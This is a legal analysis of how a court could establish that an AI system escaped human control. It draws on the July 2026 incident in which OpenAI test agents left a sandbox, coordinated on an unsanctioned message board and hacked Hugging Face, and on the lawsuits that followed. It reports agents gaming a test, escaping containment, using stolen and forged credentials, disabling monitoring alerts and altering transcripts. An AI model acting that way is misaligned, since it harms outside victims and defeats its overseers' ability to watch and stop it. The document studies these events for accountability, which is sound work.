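# What evidence could show in court that an AI system had escaped human control

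## What a court would have to decide

Loss of control of an AI system occurs when the system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it, and those people do not or cannot stop it. The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that people might fail to keep in check (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The issue became a matter for courts once companies began running agents, which are AI models with access to tools, so that they can run code or log in to a server without a person approving each step. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over experimental agents that left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI.

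US judges and juries decide whether someone was negligent, sold a defective product, created a nuisance or broke a particular statute. They will not rule on loss of control itself, because US law has no claim by that name. Loss of control matters when it helps one side prove or resist one of those claims, and what a party has to prove about it depends on how the phrase came into the case.

### How loss of control enters a lawsuit

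A statute can impose a legal duty when a developer loses control of an AI system. In California, if a developer loses control of a very large model and somebody dies, the developer must report it to the state, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer fails to do so. The court's decision in such a case would depend almost entirely on the statute's wording.

A court could decide a negligence case without defining loss of control, because an AI system's escape would only be evidence that its developer was careless. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of an AI bill. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from affecting other systems. If an agent got out and broke into someone's systems,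 the victim would argue that a careful developer builds a sandbox strong enough for the agent inside it, and that the escape suggests carelessness.

Product liability focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct, so the escape would be a sign of a defect. Public nuisance is broader and covers conduct that endangers the public. A state can ask a judge to end the danger before it injures anyone. Government lawyers tend to plead several theories together. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and two forms of deception, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

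The defendant can also raise loss of control, as an excuse: the system acted on its own.

### The statutory definitions

The most detailed text in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

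- someone accesses, alters or takes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that shape its output) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided that this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

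"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

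The California Legislature never defined "loss of control," so a court would have to decide what it means, and the text supports two readings. The Act lists missing supervision and evasion of control separately under catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a model is not out of control merely because it was left unsupervised. The state could answer that the Act's own terms require it to be construed liberally, in line with its purposes.

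The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception item. If researchers build a test to see whether a model will lie to its overseers, and it does, that is not an incident. If the same model lies to its overseers during an ordinary coding test, the exclusion does not apply, though the state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Nor does the exclusion apply if a model under test escapes and injures someone.

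New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions as California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to a law-firm summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the attorney general sues to collect the penalty for failing to report an incident. The victim of a break-in cannot sue under the RAISE Act and would have to bring an ordinary claim such as negligence.

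In Europe the nearest text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as a risk and sets no injury threshold. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the definition as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

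### Research definitions, and one event measured against them all

Researchers disagree mainly about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 reserves the term for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, apply it when an operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". A 2025 RAND report, in the wording of *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), requires only that "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The loosest definition is in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise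 it, a system need only behave contrary to human instruction or operate beyond its intended scope.

An invented case shows how much these differ. A developer gives an agent a hacking exercise and tells it to stay inside the sandbox. The agent finds a flaw, reaches the internet, logs in to another company's servers with a stolen password and copies some files. Nobody at the developer notices until the other company calls three days later. An engineer then shuts the agent down within a minute. The clean-up costs $2 million, and no one is injured.

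| Definition | Does the invented case meet it? |
|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53: loss of control | No. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury. |
| California Legislature, SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not. The damage is a tiny fraction of $1 billion. |
| California Legislature, SB 53: deception | Not on these facts. It might be if the agent had also falsified what its monitors saw. |
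| New York State Assembly, RAISE Act | The same answers as in California. |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Arguable. The off switch worked, but the agent did not reliably follow directions. |
| International AI Safety Report | No. One telephone call restored control. |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Arguable. Staff could have stopped the agent had they known, but they cannot un-copy the files. |
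| RAND | Probably, if a court accepts that the consequences were potentially catastrophic. |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes. The agent disobeyed an instruction. |

So one witness could testify that the developer "lost control," another could deny it, and both could be telling the truth. The reporting duties also differ. California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the break-in. A developer that had signed the European Code might have to report it within five days, the deadline that BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report would not have to mention "loss of control."

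Chin and colleagues offer an explanation for the disagreement. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular. In the invented case, the engineer running the exercise had lost control of the agent's network traffic, while the company still controlled the underlying machines. The definition is too broad to be a legal test, but it gives a court good reason to ask about particular people and a particular act rather than only whether control was lost.

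### Five facts

Broken down that way, a finding that an AI system escaped human control needs five facts.

1. Someone set a limit. It may be an instruction ("work only in this folder") or a barrier, such as a sandbox with no route to the internet. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to tidy a customer database and it deletes half the records. If nobody had ruled out deletion, the shopkeeper gave a poor instruction and nothing escaped. A harder case is a barrier that existed only on paper. Meta has blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model under test reach the internet and hack another company, as Tucker reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

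2. The system crossed the limit. A login record on a victim's server shows that somebody used a password. It does not show whether that somebody was the agent, an engineer at the developer or an unrelated thief who had bought the same password.

3. No person directed or permitted the crossing. If an engineer told the agent to fetch the test answers from another company's server, this was an ordinary break-in with a new tool. Permission can also be silent. A manager who sees agents leave the sandbox on Monday and restarts them unchanged on Tuesday has arguably allowed what they do on Tuesday.

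4. Those responsible did not or could not stop it. If an engineer sees the alert and cuts the connection ten seconds later, before the agent has done anything, the agent has crossed a line but the company has kept control.

5. The crossing caused the harm. A hospital's booking system fails on the night an agent gets into it. If a technician finds that a worn-out disk failed, the intrusion is real and the hospital still cannot recover the cost of the outage.

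A claimant seldom needs all five. In a negligence suit, the victim can argue in the alternative that the defendant's staff either told the agent to act as it did or failed to prevent it, and that the defendant is liable either way. The absence of human direction hardly matters in such a suit, but it matters a good deal when a statute makes loss of control an element, and it may decide a criminal case.

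Some researchers would drop the requirement of separate harm. Barrett and colleagues report a view that losing control over an AI is itself a psychological harm, whatever follows from it. A court would probably require more before awarding damages. A state suing to end a nuisance is in a better position, since its case is about danger to the public.

### Nobody could stop it, or nobody was watching

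The fourth fact covers two different situations. In one, people try to stop the agent and fail, for example because it has copied itself to a server they cannot reach or has locked them out. In the other, any employee could stop the agent with a single command, but nobody is watching it. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by Barrett and colleagues, similarly distinguishes "active" loss of control, where the system undermines human control, from "passive" loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

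Proving that nobody could stop an agent takes different evidence from proving that nobody was watching it. For the first, a party needs records of the attempts to stop the agent and an expert who can explain why they failed. For the second, it needs staff rosters, alert settings and the time at which someone first opened the log. An unwatched agent makes a simple negligence case, because watching it would have taken little effort. If nobody could have stopped the agent, then failing to stop it wasn't careless, and the claimant has to argue that an earlier decision was, such as starting the agent at all or giving it network access.

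California mostly alleges that OpenAI failed to watch its system. The California Attorney General stresses that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. But failure to watch is harder to distinguish from active loss of control if the agent is the reason nobody was watching. California also alleges, as Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had found agents inside the company able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An empty alert log could then mean either that staff were inattentive or that an agent had disabled the alerts, and the second possibility would move the case towards active loss of control.

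### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

In most US civil cases, a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Some civil questions require "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning the fact must be highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges do not assign official percentages to the two higher standards.

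SB 53's whistleblower protections use two of the three standards of proof. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that a prohibited reason contributed to the company's action. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. SB 53 doesn't specify a standard for proving loss of control, so the usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, would presumably apply.

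Splitting the question into five facts means a claimant can win even when it is unlikely that all five are true. Suppose the evidence makes each fact 70 per cent likely. If the facts were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Yet US jurors generally weigh each element separately, so the claimant would win because each fact is more likely than not. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction problem. It is less serious in practice because the facts overlap. One good log can show that there was a limit, that the system crossed it and that no human told it to, so if one of these facts is true, the others probably are too.

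"Burden of proof" also covers two separate duties. The first is to produce enough evidence that a reasonable jury could find the fact. A party that fails to do this loses before the jury considers the matter. The second is to persuade, and the party with this duty loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the victim of a break-in has login records that lead back to the developer's network. Those records may well be enough for a jury to consider whether the developer's agent broke in. The developer holds the record of the agent's run, and if it offers nothing in reply, it risks losing even though the victim still has the duty to persuade. Legislatures can shift these duties with a presumption, or remove the need to prove carelessness through strict liability.

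The hardest of the five facts to prove is the negative one, that no person directed or permitted the crossing. The side that relies on this fact usually has to prove it. A state that seeks a penalty for an unreported loss of control must prove that loss. A civil defendant that offers the system's independence as an affirmative defence, a separate reason why it should not pay, would normally have to prove that independence. In a criminal case, however, the prosecution must prove intent, so a company that blames the agent only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

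### Accusation and defence

Proof that an agent escaped its controls can therefore help either side. In an interview with Tucker, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner never meant the tiger to hurt anyone but is still responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. On this view, the escape is evidence against the company. The California Attorney General makes a similar argument in the complaint, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

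In a criminal trial over the same escape, loss of control would be close to a complete defence, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who "knowingly" enter a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents into other networks, and that an agent's own intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". But Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, thought the department had statutes that could apply to a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

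California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer therefore can't argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do what it did, and much of the evidence will be the same. The wording also fits a victim's claim for damages more easily than a state's suit for civil penalties, where it is less clear who "the plaintiff" that suffered the harm would be.

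New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. It is unclear whether the model's own behaviour can be such a "factor", and a court would have to decide.

The two uses conflict over foreseeability. An escape is a better excuse if it was surprising, but each escape makes the next one less so. If California can prove its figure of 80, OpenAI will struggle to call a later loss of control unforeseeable. According to Boone's report, the company has replied publicly that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also amounts to conceding that the danger was well known. Even if the danger was well known by November, however, it may not have been in July, when the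 agents got out.

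## The Hugging Face intrusion and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to the public with more safeguards, and the other was an in-house research model trained to be persistent and to work in groups. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software with a known weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got inside. OpenAI said in a technical report the following month that it ran the test in a sandbox and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

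### From the test to the break-in

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July after agents briefly interrupted them by breaking into a software service inside the test environment. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from each other. Some had impossible tasks because the weakness they had to use turned out to be unusable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces what followed mostly to these agents. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the software service they all shared.

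On the evening of 8 July one agent began leaving messages there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this unsanctioned message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

The agents also got out of the sandbox. Some reached the public internet on 8 July, and another got past OpenAI's network controls the next night. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they altered a private repository, but the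 change never went into use.

The investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents chose Hugging Face. According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about an automated scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack had nothing to do with its business.

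### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its network, where agents had gained administrator access in later test runs. Staff did not at first connect this activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

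On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in to its systems, and that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in and said so publicly on 21 July.

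In its report, OpenAI gives more credit to its own alert and enquiries than the California Attorney General does. The two versions are compatible, since Hugging Face's announcement came first and the alert concerned different activity. In both versions, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

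### Who investigated

OpenAI reconstructed the agents' activity itself and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Hugging Face examined its own systems. OpenAI also invited two research nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, some of them incomplete or altered by the agents.

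METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

A court should be careful about treating OpenAI's report and the METR report as two separate confirmations of the same account. OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the researchers' analysis in its own report. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to check it. Hugging Face's records are stronger corroboration because OpenAI never controlled them.

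### How long the attack lasted

Published figures for the attack's length range from under 13 hours to several days, mostly because they use different start and end points.

| Account | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several | Under 13 hours |
| Wijk and colleagues | The attack, until many of the agents' runs ended | 11 to 12 July, then winding down |
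| California Attorney General | The attack on Hugging Face | About two and a half days |
| OpenAI | The compromise of Hugging Face's servers | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI | The same, plus the search for Hugging Face credentials | 10 to 13 July |
| OpenAI | From the agents' first internet access to the first containment measures | 8 to 20 July |

Time zones also make the dates less clear. Wijk and colleagues give times in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in July, so an event late in the evening in California is dated the following day. Their investigation stopped at 13 July, and they could not explain why so many agents' runs ended early on the 12th.

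How the time is counted affects the fourth fact, whether those responsible did not or could not stop the system. A defendant would prefer the 13-hour count, which fell over a weekend (11 July was a Saturday) and left little time to react. A claimant would count from 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet, and ask why OpenAI took 12 days to contain them.

### California's complaint

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on behalf of the People of California in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders for anyone the state identifies later. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

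One claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, but that both the sandboxing and the monitoring were inadequate. Because this claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements matched its conduct, the state could in principle win it even if no agent had ever reached Hugging Face. The attack is still the state's best evidence that the assurances were false.

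The other claim is public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing is a continuing threat to any computer or network connected to the internet. A single past incident would be weak support for that claim, which is presumably why the complaint covers so many others. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists alleged incidents at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. The state also alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

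California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the practices it objects to. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also asks the court to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible. Californian courts decide case by case what counts as one violation. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted once, the penalty would be $1.75 million per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, the total could be far larger. The injunction may matter more than either total, since it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

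The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models could hack and that they sometimes behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. The state also says that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for testing, put the models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, not a "rogue" system.

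Bonta describes the event both as "OpenAI's attack" and as a "loss of control". The state's theory needs both descriptions because it treats the failure to control the agents as the company's own misconduct. Under that theory, the state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face hacked.

OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out, and it pointed to what it had done since July. In the statement that Smalley quotes, a spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, "commissioned" an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In August, according to Insurance Journal, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. These measures may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but they do not address the allegation about what OpenAI knew before July.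 The state disputes OpenAI's claim that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### The nonprofit's suit

Seven weeks earlier, on 29 September 2026, a small legal nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, also in San Francisco Superior Court. It brought the suit with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

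LASST also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another statute, in this case California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". Separately, it argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions.

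The word "knowingly" is the difficult one for LASST. It relies on Civil Code section 1714.46, which rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but it still has to prove that someone at OpenAI knew about the access. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Willful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding finding out. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation more bluntly, saying that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were "running amok".

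That would be a much stronger accusation than carelessness. Proof of actual knowledge would also undermine the claim that control was lost, since silence can amount to permission. California can succeed by proving that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, while LASST's computer-crime theory requires proof that someone did foresee it or deliberately avoided finding out.

LASST's second problem is that the agents did not hack it. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023, in a medical association's case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, as long as the organisation had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. LASST's argument is therefore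 reasonable, though OpenAI can still dispute whether these particular hours qualify. Hugging Face would not have had this problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting.

LASST seeks injunctions and its legal fees, but no damages. One of the injunctions would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the incident serious and the suit "completely without merit".

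### Other suits and investigations

Four advocacy groups brought a broader case on 12 November, also in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen, and Whitmer is among their lawyers. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the groups allege that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents vary a lot in seriousness, and a judge would have to ask what limit the agent had crossed in each one.

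Several states began by demanding information. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that the coalition told OpenAI to preserve internal communications and data about the intrusion and how the company discovered it. Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 28 September Florida, which had sued over ChatGPT in June, asked a court for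 a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

Some state suits against OpenAI are not about escaped agents. Eight states sued on 14 October, and many of their claims echo ones that Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued later that month over a chatbot that it says gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A court could rule on the Texas case without deciding whether an agent had left a sandbox.

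The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Like California, it can therefore build a case on what the companies told the public. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

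### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI has some support for its point that other labs have the same problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (CNN, August), and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, September). The first fact would be harder to prove in the Claude cases than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, but Anthropic's models already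 had a connection, so a court would have to look for the limit in their instructions.

### The five facts in the OpenAI case

OpenAI concedes that it set a limit. It describes controls "intended to isolate" the models from the internet, so the sandbox was not open by design. It is less clear that a limit existed on the message board. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to Wijk and colleagues, they could post on the main board with only the permissions they needed to install software. If a claimant's case depended on the board alone, OpenAI could say that it had intended this barrier but never put it in place. A case based on the break-in at Hugging Face would not have that problem.

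OpenAI also does not deny that its agents crossed the limit. The evidence is unusually good because the two companies' records match. OpenAI found credentials in its agents' files, and Hugging Face knew that an attacker had taken the same ones. The main remaining dispute is over which model did what. OpenAI stresses that the research model drove the attack and that it never intended to release that model. California can reply that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face worker and copied private data, and that customers were using a version of the same model.

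The third fact, that no person directed or permitted the crossing, will be the most disputed. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and neither California nor LASST alleges that an employee ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But on the question of permission, LASST alleges knowledge or willful blindness, and California alleges that the company ignored or missed warnings. The METR report can't settle this, because it covers what the agents wrote and did, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its remit. Messages between OpenAI's staff in the days before 11 July would be more useful. The states told OpenAI to keep those messages, among other records, and California says that it has received very little so far.

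On the fourth fact, OpenAI's own dates show that it did not stop the attack, because the compromise of Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the alert came on the 19th. But OpenAI could probably have stopped it. Once its staff understood what was happening, they shut down the active tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, much of it within hours. This therefore looks like a failure to monitor the agents. OpenAI also concedes that the safeguards in its commercial products, which it left off during the test, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its best answer is that it could not have measured the models' full abilities with all its safeguards on, but a claimant would ask why it couldn't have left the monitoring on and turned off only the blocking.

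Harm to Hugging Face is easy to show because OpenAI itself lists the servers, credentials and code that the agents reached. But Hugging Face is not suing, so LASST has to connect the attack to its own lost hours, and OpenAI could say that LASST chose to spend that time. For the nuisance claim, California has to show a continuing danger to the public, and OpenAI will point to the tests it shut down and the models it locked away in July. The state's strongest response would be evidence that agents have escaped again since then.

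## Logs and transcripts

Computers automatically record much of what an AI agent does, and those records would be the main evidence in a dispute over loss of control. The developer holds the transcript of each run, which contains the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions, and the results of those actions. It also holds network logs, settings and alerts. The victim has its own logs, and cloud companies between the two may have more. If a court admits these records, each type helps prove some of the five facts but is little use for the rest.

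### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Someone set a limit | Whether the settings matched what staff intended |
| Network and access logs | The system crossed the limit | Who or what was using the account |
| Credential records | The system crossed the limit | Whether someone stole or forged the credential |
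| Transcripts | No person directed the crossing | What staff told each other elsewhere |
| Alert and shutdown records | Those responsible did not or could not stop it | Whether anyone understood the alert |
| The victim's logs | The crossing caused the harm | What the agent's instructions were |

A configuration file determines what an agent's machine can connect to, so it is the most direct evidence of a barrier. A party needs the version in force at the time. OpenAI varied its settings between workloads and tightened them on 5 and 6 July, shortly before the agents got out, and again on 20 July, so settings copied in August would reveal little about the barrier on 8 July. The agent's instructions are also evidence. In the Claude incidents, a misconfiguration left the internet open, but the prompts said there was no internet access, and Anthropic found that none of them stated which systems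 were in scope. The prompts would be evidence that staff believed in a limit that, according to the configuration file, did not exist.

Access logs identify accounts rather than the people or agents using them. Until early July, OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for an internal software service, so an entry under that login could have come from any of them. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that belonged to real users, so a log there could have pointed to an innocent customer. The agents also relayed traffic through a server that an unrelated company was renting. Credential records partly solve this problem because they show who issued a login and to whom. But these records can mislead too. At one point the agents forged administrator credentials, and OpenAI's service accepted them as genuine.

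Transcripts are the best evidence of whether people directed the agents, because they contain the instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' original instructions told them to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the test. That supports OpenAI's position that it set a limit and that nobody told the agents to cross it. Human direction is harder to trace when agents give each other orders. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. A court that found an order to attack in one transcript would have to trace it through others to learn whether a person gave the first order. Transcripts also would not include an instruction that a manager gave an engineer in a meeting.

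Alert records show when a warning reached staff and what they did about it. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool flagged scanning activity inside the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the network, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. For a claimant, that short entry may be more useful than many transcripts, because it concerns what people knew and allowed.

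Shutdown records prove that somebody gave an order, but not that everything stopped. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on the 29th. A shutdown record might also explain why a large share of the attacking agents, along with the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The stoppage proves little about control if the cause was a crash. If an engineer ended the runs, someone at OpenAI was able to stop the agents during the attack, and a claimant would ask what that person had seen.

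### What a developer should keep

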